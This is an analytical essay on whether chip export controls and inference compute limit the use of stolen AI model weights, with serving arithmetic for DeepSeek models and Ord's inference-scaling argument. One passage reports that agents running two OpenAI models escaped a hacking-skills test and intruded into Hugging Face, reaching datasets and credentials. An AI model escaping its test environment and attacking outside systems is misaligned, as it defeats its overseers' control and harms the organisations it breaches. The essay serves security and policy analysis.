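# Inference compute as a limit on the use of stolen AI models

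## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

Inference compute is the processing power used to run an AI model, as distinct from the power used to train it. Some analysts of AI policy think the need for it limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. A spy service that copies the files of a leading American model still needs chips to run it, and it needs far more of them to get the work of a million AI workers than that of a few hundred. If these analysts are right, American controls on the sale of AI chips remain largely effective even after a theft. China is the usual example because the controls mainly target it and most of the data concern it.

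### Weights, chips and copies

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". During training, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for months, and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output is good enough. The developer then stops adjusting them and puts the model to use.

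At that point the developer has a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop. Copying the file leaves the original where it was, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) treats theft over a network as a problem of moving a lot of data out of a data centre before anyone notices. Anyone with the full set of weights and suitable software can run the model without asking its developer. That freedom also attracts hackers to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Ding and Anderson point out in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers can run such models on their own machines and configure the settings themselves.

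Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, pieces about three quarters of an English word long, and the chips use the weights to compute one new token at a time until the answer is complete. Every token takes chip time, however the operator got the weights. A stolen model therefore differs from a stolen spreadsheet program, which runs on any laptop. The thief avoids the cost of training, which the developer has already paid, but has to pay for inference with every use.

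Two units, replicas and copies, measure how much a thief can run. A replica is one full set of weights loaded on chips and ready to serve requests; for a large model it usually takes up several chips. A copy is one stream of work by the model, such as one conversation, or one agent (a model working through a task in many steps, with tools) repairing a program. One replica serves many copies at once. As an invented example, suppose a replica needs 8 chips and serves 50 copies. An actor with an inference fleet of 8,000 chips, meaning all the chips it can devote to running models, can then run 1,000 replicas and 50,000 copies. An actor with seven chips can't run even one replica unless it finds a way to fit the model on less hardware.

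The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing, writes in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that they restrict China's imports of advanced AI chips, its purchases of the equipment for making such chips, and its use of leading manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. The US first banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Some restricted technology has still reached China since then, which Heim criticises at length. But a government has far more chances to interfere with a chip than with a file, because somebody has to make, ship and install the chip, and the government can interfere at each of those steps.

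### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A thief who steals a model's weights gains the weights but not the chips to run them.
2. Most of the model's economic, military and research value grows with the number of copies at work.
3. Chips limit the number of copies.
4. Export controls limit the thief's chips.

Therefore the controls still bind after a theft.

Export controls "bind" if the thief gets less out of the stolen model than it would if it could buy chips freely. Comparing the thief's chip fleet with the victim's doesn't establish this, because China could have a tenth of America's chips for reasons that have little to do with export controls, such as having less money or electricity. The shortage would then limit the thief, but the controls would add nothing to it.

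The conclusion also has a strong and a weak reading, which are easy to confuse. The strong reading is that a stolen model is worth little to anyone without a large fleet of AI chips, while the weak reading is only that it is worth less to them than it would be with one.

A toy calculation shows how far apart these are. Let *f* be the fraction of the model's value that a handful of copies can deliver, and let the rest grow in proportion to the number of copies. Let *r* be the thief's actual fleet as a fraction of the fleet it would have had without controls. The thief then keeps a share of the value equal to

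$$f + (1 - f) \times r$$

If *r* is one tenth and a handful of copies provides none of the value, the thief keeps 10% of the value, and the strong reading looks about right. If a handful provides half the value, the thief keeps 55%. If it provides nine tenths, the thief keeps 91%, and the controls have done very little. Diminishing returns also help the thief. Even if *f* is zero, a tenth of the fleet yields about 32% of the value when value grows with the square root of the number of copies. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They show that the strong reading holds only if *f* and *r* are both small and returns are close to proportional, while the weak reading requires only that extra copies are worth something and that the controls leave the thief with fewer chips.

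The weak reading is therefore hard to deny, and it is enough to justify keeping chip controls after a theft. Only the strong reading could justify relaxing security around the weights, and it requires much stronger evidence.

### Who has argued it

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, comes closest to stating the claim outright in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He considers a future in which developers improve their models mainly by spending more computation on each task, and concludes that stealing weights would then gain less, because "the thief would still have to pay" for that computation. He adds that running costs would far exceed the cost of training if the thief meant to use the model on roughly the scale of today's leading models, so this condition does not cover a thief who plans to use it much less. Ord's argument is also about cost, which a rich state can pay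 if someone will sell to it. To show that chip controls would limit the use of stolen weights, the argument needs the fourth premise, which Ord's passage on theft does not supply.

Heim's argument starts from models of equal quality. In the RAND commentary, he expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and thought this mattered less than people feared, because the United States had roughly ten times the computing capacity and could run proportionally more "virtual employees". He didn't discuss theft there, so applying his reasoning to stolen weights is an inference, though a natural one, since theft is one way to reach equal quality. By December 2026, Chinese models had not quite caught up. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the best of them about six months behind and American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A successful theft would immediately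 close the gap in quality without changing the gap in chips.

This reasoning has a weakness, though. A country that reaches parity by its own efforts, like the competitor Heim describes, has to keep using chips for training to stay there. A country that reaches parity by theft can use some of those chips for inference instead, so it may run more copies with the same national stock of chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) state the general principle behind the second and third premises in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and "the number of AI chips on which they could run". But their plan for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states calls for chip controls and guarding the weights as separate measures, and doesn't treat the first as a substitute for the second. Calling for both makes sense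 if a few copies of a very capable model are enough for a catastrophe, which is the case where the strong reading fails.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Searches of the public record up to December 2026 found no confirmed theft of the closed weights of a frontier model, meaning one at least as advanced as the best models of its time. The nearest case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports the company's admission that the breach, in early October, reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, specifies that the models were incomplete weights belonging to customers.

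The October breaches at Fireworks fall well short of the kind of theft the argument is about. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*), so much of what the intruders could reach was probably customised versions of models that anyone can download. Brown and colleagues also assume that an incomplete set of weights is far less valuable than a full one. Investigators blamed the early October breach on a criminal group seeking money and did not mention a state.

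An intrusion at Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, drew more attention in July 2026 because AI agents carried it out. Five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, according to a commentary from LawAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists internal datasets and several credentials among what the agents reached, and reports no theft of weights.

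How much comfort to take from an empty record is another matter. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. The Fireworks case shows how slowly the facts can emerge even when a company is looking: its first notice, 林 reports, said that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and the correction came about a month later. People in the field clearly regard theft as a live threat. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority of all. Better sharing of information about incidents came second, which suggests that they don't think much of the present public record either. (Several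 of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security, as the paper discloses.)

News reports often use "stealing a model" for quite different acts, and these leave the thief with different needs for chips.

| What the thief takes | What the thief then has | Chips the thief must still find |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Chips for inference |
| Outputs, for distillation | Material for training an imitation | Chips to train the imitation, then chips for inference |
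| Trade secrets | Code, designs or know-how | Chips for a full training run, then chips for inference |
| Access, through stolen keys or accounts | Use of the model until the owner notices | None |

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is the act with the best public documentation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes billions of tokens extracted through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies obtained the models' outputs but never had their weights. Models trained this way typically perform significantly worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues, though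 they can also be smaller and so cheaper to run.

Stolen access differs from other kinds of model theft because the thief runs the model on the victim's chips. In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a digital key exposed online for about two months. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that the key gave anyone who found it access to at least 60 private models. Criminals now resell such access. Greig cites Google researchers who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day at one victim, and totals of $1 million at some. Those bills are decent evidence that running a model is a large part of what it costs to use one. Stolen access is also a limit of the argument, since someone who hijacks both the model and the chips avoids the shortage that export controls create.

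### What each premise depends on

Stealing a model does not give the thief any chips, almost by definition, but the thief may already have some. How much those chips help depends on how a state would divide them between running the stolen model and training its own. It also depends on whether the stolen model is out of date before any more chips are in place.

Which of the two readings is right depends on the premise about value. That premise depends on which uses of a model gain value as the number of copies grows, and on how much harm or profit a thief can get from only a few chips. Doing office work across a whole economy needs many copies, but finding one serious flaw in a widely used program might need only a few.

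How many copies of a model a given number of chips can run is mostly an engineering question, as is how much long reasoning and agents increase the computation needed for each task. Efficiency gains reduce that computation. If the same work needs half as many chips next year, the existing chips can do twice as much of it, so the limit loosens even if no more chips are imported.

Whether export controls limit the thief's supply of chips depends on how many China can buy, smuggle, rent abroad or make at home, and on whether controls on the memory that AI chips need can close some of those routes. The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 is relevant to both chip supply and the threat of theft, because it aimed to control chips and model weights together.

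Open-weight models are the closest thing to a test of the whole argument. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else is in the position of a successful thief, who has the model but still needs to find the chips to run it.

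## How many copies of a model can a given number of chips run?

A thousand AI chips of the kind the Chinese company DeepSeek used in early 2025 can run roughly 50,000 copies of a large model at once, with each copy writing about 21 tokens a second. With the best hardware of 2026, a thousand chips can probably run more than 100,000 copies of a larger model. On older chips, the number can fall below 4,000 when each copy is working through a long coding session. The range is wide because the number of copies also depends on the model, the length of the text, the speed of each copy and the quality of the software.

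### From a request to an answer

Before a model can do anything, its weights have to fit in the chips' memory. Engineers call each number in the weights a parameter, so

$$\text{weight memory} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each. DeepSeek ran the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Each H800 has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server, or node, with eight of them has 640 GB, slightly too little to hold the parameters. Nine chips could hold them but would have only about 49 GB left for the other data needed to run the model.

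Keeping most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory avoids this requirement but is slow. A guide on the Chinese developer forum CSDN describes KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University that runs the full 671-billion-parameter model with a single graphics chip and about 382 GB of server memory. This setup generates at most 14 tokens a second, which might be enough for one user who is willing to wait.

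Once the weights are loaded, the chips read the prompt, a stage called prefill. They can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so they use each weight many times for every trip to memory, and processing speed is the main limit. Each token needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter:

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters}$$

Active parameters are the ones that take part in computing a given token. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model: most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time, so a token costs about 74 billion operations. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), a collection of its serving software, lists a program that reaches 1,350 trillion operations a second on chips of this generation.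 At that rate one chip could read about 18,000 tokens a second. (The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.)

Writing the answer, which engineers call decode, puts more strain on memory. Each token depends on the one before, so for every new token the chips have to fetch the active weights from memory again. They also have to fetch the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens:

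$$\text{KV cache per stream} = \text{bytes per token} \times \text{tokens so far}$$

DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 5,000 tokens takes up 0.35 GB. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its processor, then puts a ceiling on writing speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

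SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, gives the example in its *InferenceX Articles* of a node of eight Nvidia B200 chips running GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model. The node can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, and each token requires reading about 21 GB of active weights at four bits per parameter, so the ceiling for a single user is about 3,000 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower, mainly because the chips lose time starting and synchronising thousands of small programs. The fastest software SemiAnalysis tested stored the weights at eight bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 1,500 tokens a second, and reached about 500 for one user.

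Serving one user at a time is very wasteful, since the chips fetch tens of gigabytes to produce a single token. Operators therefore batch requests: the chips fetch a set of weights once and use it for every stream that needs it. With *B* streams,

$$\text{speed per stream} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{weights read per step} + B \times \text{KV cache per stream}}$$

and total output is *B* times that speed. While the weights make up most of the bottom line, an extra stream costs almost nothing. The gain fades once the caches dominate, the processors become the limit or the memory is full.

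Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches, because different tokens use different experts. If every expert were equally likely to be chosen, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer, so the chips would read nearly all of the model's 671 GB at every step. That is six or seven gigabytes per token, compared with 37 for a lone user and less than a tenth of a gigabyte with 10,000 streams. An operator with few users or few chips can't get most of this reduction.

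### DeepSeek's figures from early 2025

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces in full the statistics DeepSeek published on its service for the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size, together ran on an average of 226.75 nodes, or about 1,814 H800 chips. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. A node assigned to input processed about 73,700 tokens a second, and a node assigned to output generated about 14,800. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second.

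These numbers are consistent with each other. At the stated rates, reading 608 billion tokens a day takes 95.5 nodes and writing 168 billion takes 131.4, for a total of 226.9 nodes, almost exactly the reported average. This match rules out a misprint or a confusion between chips and nodes, but it doesn't prove the figures are true, since DeepSeek may have calculated the rates from the totals.

At 21 tokens a second per copy, a node that writes 14,800 tokens a second can run about 705 copies, or 88 per chip. That overstates what a whole fleet can run, because the writing nodes depend on other nodes to read the prompts. DeepSeek's entire service wrote about 1.94 million tokens a second, enough for about 92,600 copies. Counting the chips that read as well as those that write, this is 408 copies per node, or 51 per chip. At 51 copies per chip, 1,000 chips can run 51,000 copies, 100,000 chips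 about 5 million, and a million chips about 51 million.

Twenty-one tokens a second is about 950 English words a minute, more than 20 times the speed of an ordinary typist. A copy running all day at that speed generates 1.8 million tokens. How much useful work those tokens contain depends on how good the model is and how many tokens it needs for each task.

Memory wasn't the tightest constraint for DeepSeek. Each token was generated from an average of 4,989 tokens of preceding text, so the 88 streams on each chip needed about 31 GB of cache, out of 80 GB of memory. The weights took up little of the rest, because DeepSeek spread a single set of experts over 18 nodes when generating text. The 144 chips in those nodes therefore formed a single replica, which ran about 12,700 copies.

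### A larger model from 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much bigger successor to V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Each token therefore takes about 98 billion operations, a third more than with V3. DeepSeek stores the experts at four bits per parameter, so the weights take up a little over 800 GB. If processing were the only limit, the number of copies per chip would fall from 51 to about 39.

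DeepSeek shrank the KV cache by a much larger factor than it enlarged the model. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's, and V3.2 was already an efficient model in 2025. V4-Pro needs about 5 kilobytes of cache per token, judging by the figures for its smaller relatives in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), while V3 needs 70. A session of 88,000 tokens therefore takes up about 0.45 GB with V4-Pro, not much more than V3 needs for 5,000 tokens.

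That length is realistic for agents. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* replayed recorded coding sessions and found that the median input was 88,000 tokens and a tenth of inputs were longer than 272,000. The median output was 413 tokens.

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures the number of copies more directly. It also replays coding sessions, and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while keeping each above a set speed. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), a blog post relaying the results for V4-Pro, gives 61,354 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, and 2,594 for the older H200. Nvidia's own account gives a similar ratio, "up to 20x", and lists speed targets of 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent. The blog's numbers are for the benchmark's first tier, which is probably the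 slower target.

Converting megawatts to chips requires assuming how much power each chip draws. If a GB300 chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's power, a megawatt supplies 500 chips and each serves about 120 agents. If an H200 draws 1.4 kilowatts on the same basis, each serves between three and four agents. These estimates could easily be off by a third. Agents also spend part of their time waiting for tools, so fewer streams are generating text at any moment than there are agents.

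The H200 does worse here than the weaker H800, which served 51 copies of V3, partly because the sessions are longer and the model is larger. SemiAnalysis also found that the H200 competes well on V4 with few users but lacks the fast memory to serve many. How the chips are linked matters too. The B300, a chip similar to the GB300 but used in servers of eight, served 21,053 agents per megawatt, about a third of the figure for the GB300 rack. A thief's chips might therefore differ in value by a factor of 30 depending on their generation and how they are connected, which a simple count of chips would not show.

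### What moves the number

For a given model and chip, the speed of each copy probably has the largest effect on how many copies can run, so a claim that a fleet can run a million copies means very little without a speed. Small batches make each copy faster but waste most of the chip's capacity. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user reduced each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Each chip produced a thirtieth of the output and each copy used ten times as much of it, so the chip ran about 300 times fewer copies. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200*, raising R1's speed on the H200 from 59 to 136 tokens a second per user cut output per chip from 422 tokens a second to 40 and the number of copies by a factor of about 24.

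A model's total parameters determine how many chips a replica needs, while its active parameters determine how much computation each token takes. If processing speed is the limit, doubling the active parameters halves the number of copies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network that activates 16 billion of them to write a token and 8 billion to read one. Writing a token therefore takes less than half the operations DeepSeek-V3 needs, though the two models are broadly similar in total size.

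Longer texts take up more cache, so a chip can hold fewer streams. With V3, the 31 GB that held 88 streams at DeepSeek's average length would hold only five at 88,000 tokens. V4-Pro avoids most of this loss. A thief has to accept the victim's cache design, because changing it generally means training the model further.

Numerical precision, the number of bits per parameter, is easier for a thief to change. Going from eight bits to four halves the weight memory, which shrinks V3 from 671 GB to about 336 GB, so it fits on a single H800 node with memory to spare. It also raises the bandwidth ceiling on writing, by up to a factor of two when the weights make up most of the data the chips read from memory. It may not speed up reading, though. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing hardware handles the model's mix of four-bit and eight-bit numbers no faster than eight-bit numbers alone. Compression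 can also reduce quality. DeepSeek trained V4 to tolerate four-bit weights, but a thief who compressed a model without this training would have to test how much worse it became.

Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical capacity that does useful work, can be low. More than half of the input tokens DeepSeek's nodes handled in February 2025 were repeats loaded from stored caches. Excluding those, each chip read about 4,000 tokens a second, 22% of the ceiling of 18,000. Writing speed is limited by memory speed, which DeepSeek measured at 3,000 GB a second. At that speed, a chip can read its whole 80 GB of memory about 37 times a second, so a chip with full memory could give each user up to 37 tokens a second. DeepSeek delivered 20 to 22, even though its chips' memory wasn't full. It also needed spare capacity for busy hours, since it used 278 nodes at the daily peak and 227 on average.

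Software that serves a model efficiently takes time to write. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that the model's performance improved a hundredfold within 26 days of tracking. A gain that large must mostly reflect a poor starting point. Still, it suggests that a thief who takes a closed model's weights but not its serving software would start with far fewer copies than the hardware allows. A competent team would need weeks or months to close this gap, or perhaps less if AI systems write most of the code.

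### Closed models

The sizes of leading closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, are not public, so outsiders cannot accurately calculate how many copies a chip could run. A deliberately wide guess is that such a model has 50 to 500 billion active parameters. If output falls in proportion to active parameters and everything else matches DeepSeek's service, an H800 would run about 4 copies at the largest size and 38 at the smallest. Both figures might be too high if the model has a large cache or processes very long text, and newer chips would raise both.

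| Model, chip and use | Copies per chip | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800, DeepSeek's users in 2025 | 51 | 51,000 | 5.1 million | 51 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H200, coding agents | about 3.6 | 3,600 | 360,000 | 3.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300, coding agents | about 120 | 120,000 | 12 million | 120 million |
| Closed model (guess) on H800, otherwise like the first row | 4 to 38 | 4,000 to 38,000 | 400,000 to 3.8 million | 4 million to 38 million |

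The figures in the columns are proportional to the number of chips, which is about right for large fleets but too high for small ones. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), which derives the serving speed of DeepSeek's model from the limits of the hardware, finds that output per node rises as more nodes share the model. So the premise that chips limit copies holds up well, and a thief with few chips can run somewhat fewer copies than a proportional estimate would give.

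### Why the training chips can run so many copies

Ord cites a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. The number is so high because a model processes so much text in training.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes as much computation as running the model on 3*D* tokens. If the training lasted *T* seconds and each copy writes *s* tokens a second, the same chips can run about

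$$\text{copies} \approx \frac{3D}{T \times s} \times e$$

where *e* is how efficiently the chips work when serving, relative to training. The size of the model cancels out, since a larger model needs more chips for training and more chips per copy in the same proportion.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. It hasn't said how long this took, but if the run lasted 90 days and each copy writes 20 tokens a second, the formula gives about 640,000 copies when *e* is one. Writing is less efficient than training, and some of the chips have to read prompts, so one fifth may be a more realistic value for *e*, which would give about 130,000 copies. A different calculation, using figures for V3, gives a similar number. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, which could run about 104,000 copies at 51 per chip.

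Amodei's estimate of "millions" is at least ten times higher, and it depends on several assumptions. The developer has to switch the whole cluster from training to inference, and the cluster has to be big enough. At 21 tokens a second each, two million copies would take about 40,000 H800s for a model like V3 and roughly 500,000 for one with 500 billion active parameters. According to Ord, Amodei also assumed that the copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed. DeepSeek's 21 tokens a second is within that range if human speed means typing speed. The estimate also assumes that each task needs a modest amount of computation. Ord points out that if tasks came to need 100 times as much, the same chips could handle only 1% as many at once.

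A thief that trains its own large models can run a stolen model on its training cluster. An organisation with a cluster like DeepSeek's, which has 2,048 chips, could run roughly 100,000 copies of a stolen model of V3's size and design if it used the cluster for nothing else.

An actor that can run a large model at a useful speed can usually run dozens of copies of it, because the weights take up the same memory whether they serve one user or a thousand. A single node of eight H200s can hold DeepSeek R1 and, judging by SemiAnalysis' measurements, serve roughly 30 to 60 users at once at 59 tokens a second each. The estimate is a range because SemiAnalysis' totals seem to include tokens read as well as written. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* includes a setup for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that also needs only eight chips, four for reading tokens and four for writing them. One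 GB300 rack, at the power assumed above, would serve nearly 9,000 coding agents running V4-Pro.

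## How do long reasoning and AI agents change the number of chips a thief needs?

How much work a thief gets from a stolen model depends on how many copies the thief's chips can run and on how much text the model writes for each task, which varies enormously. Developers have deliberately increased that amount since late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. Agents increase it further. Both changes make a shortage of chips a bigger problem for a thief who wants to use the model widely. They matter much less to a thief with a short list of important tasks, and some of the computation that developers use for reasoning ends up improving the weights, so the thief benefits from it without having to repeat it.

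### Ord's argument

Ord compares two ways of improving a model. The first is to spend more on pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, which the developer pays for once. The second is to have the model use more tokens on each task, which adds a cost every time someone uses the model. Ord calls this second approach scaling inference at deployment.

Ord compares a model that uses 100 times as many tokens per task with an equally capable model that owes its ability to pre-training. The same chips can do only 1% as many tasks with the first model. Ord notes that this can also be pictured as the same number of copies, each working at a hundredth of the speed. The same is true for a thief. In Ord's scenario, training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so stealing the weights saves the thief only the cost of training a model at that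 level. That cost was falling by about a factor of four each year.

Ord's appendix gives a way to estimate how much use it takes before running a model costs more than training it. Leaving out the later stages of training, the computation over a model's lifetime is roughly

$$C \approx ND + dNI$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of times people use the model and *I* the number of tokens per use. Running the model overtakes training it once *d* × *I* exceeds *D*. With Ord's round figures for a GPT-4-level model, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per use, that takes 10 billion uses. At 100,000 tokens per use it takes 100 million. A thief with 10,000 questions to ask at that higher rate would use a billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of what the model read in training, and so would keep practically the whole saving.

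The version of the essay that the research organisation GovAI published in October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), is more cautious. Ord says there that the shift would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He adds that longer reasoning might worsen the threat from a thief who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as gathering information about chemical or biological weapons, because more models could reach the necessary level.

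He also points out that operators can spread inference over many smaller data centres, whereas training works best in one place. He expects this to make chip export controls less effective at limiting the spread of AI, which complicates using his argument to defend them. With long reasoning, a thief needs more chips, but they can be spread across many sites, including ones too small to train a large model.

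### How much training a longer answer replaces

The first version of Ord's essay offers a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{inference}$$

By this rule, using 100 times as many tokens per task (two orders of magnitude) improves a model as much as increasing its pre-training by a factor of 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude). Ord bases the rule on two studies that predate reasoning models: Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the research organisation Epoch AI. The studies suggest that ten times as much inference is often worth between 3 and 10 times as much pre-training. That is about 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, and Ord's figure of 0.7 is near the middle.

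Applied to a thief's fixed fleet, the rule raises Ord's 1% to about 5%. Developers usually get the most out of 25 times as much pre-training by making the model about five times larger and training it on five times as much text. A model five times larger needs about five times as much computation for each token, so the fleet could do a fifth as many tasks with the larger model and a hundredth as many with the longer reasoning. A thief who steals the reasoning model can therefore do about 5% as many tasks as one who steals the larger model, which is still a large reduction.

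Newer data fit the rule fairly well. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected public test results and grouped the models by how much computation had gone into training them. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the exchange rate at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, which is almost exactly Ord's 0.7 turned upside down. (The two token counts actually differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so inference may be a slightly better substitute than that.)

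The same results suggest that the weights still matter when models reason at length. Models with more training scored higher at every inference budget. Extra tokens stopped helping beyond some point for models from every half-year of releases, though newer models could usually use more tokens before reaching it. A weaker model therefore didn't catch up with a stronger one even with unlimited tokens, so a thief who steals the stronger model gets performance that chips alone can't provide. The exchange rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in two sizes on the same day. Extra tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as fast as the smaller one's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench.

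I would not lean hard on any of these numbers.

The tests are weighted towards science and questions with checkable answers, and the training figures for closed models are estimates. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis also leaves out running many attempts and keeping the best.

Still, the rule gives a rough idea of how much quality a thief loses by having fewer chips. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips who wants to do as many tasks has to use a tenth of the tokens on each. By the rule, that is like cutting the computation used for pre-training by a factor of five. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that this computation grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so the thief would fall back by about one year's growth at that pace. The loss would be smaller if the victim was already using tokens past the point where they help.

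### What tasks cost in practice

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) calculates what agents cost per hour of human work they replace, using a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Each model is cheapest per hour at a certain task length, and its hourly cost climbs steeply on longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour, as much as a human software engineer, on tasks that take two hours. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240, roughly 25 times the cost of a 45-minute task (about $10), for less than three times the work. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been estimates, and several times too high.

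But more tokens per task don't always mean less work per chip. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job. An agent that spends ten times as many tokens on a task ten times as long gets as much done with each token as before. A thief's fleet would then finish a tenth as many tasks but do the same amount of work. The essay says that most of the progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but it illustrates the point with invented data. Ord's GPT-5 figures suggest that work per token holds steady for tasks well within a model's ability but falls near the limit.

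*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tracked eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found that agents used far more tokens than models answering ordinary coding questions, mostly because they read so much more. Quartz (2026) puts the difference at a factor of 1,000. The number of chips needed may rise by less than that, because a server reads about five tokens in the time it takes to write one, at the rates DeepSeek published. If nearly all the agent's tokens are input, it would need between 200 and 1,000 times as much chip time, depending on how much of the ordinary task was writing. Storing the text that agents reread at every step would lower the figure further.

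The number of agents the world's chips could support depends heavily on the model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight models.

For very hard problems, the cost of failed attempts can far exceed the cost of successful ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

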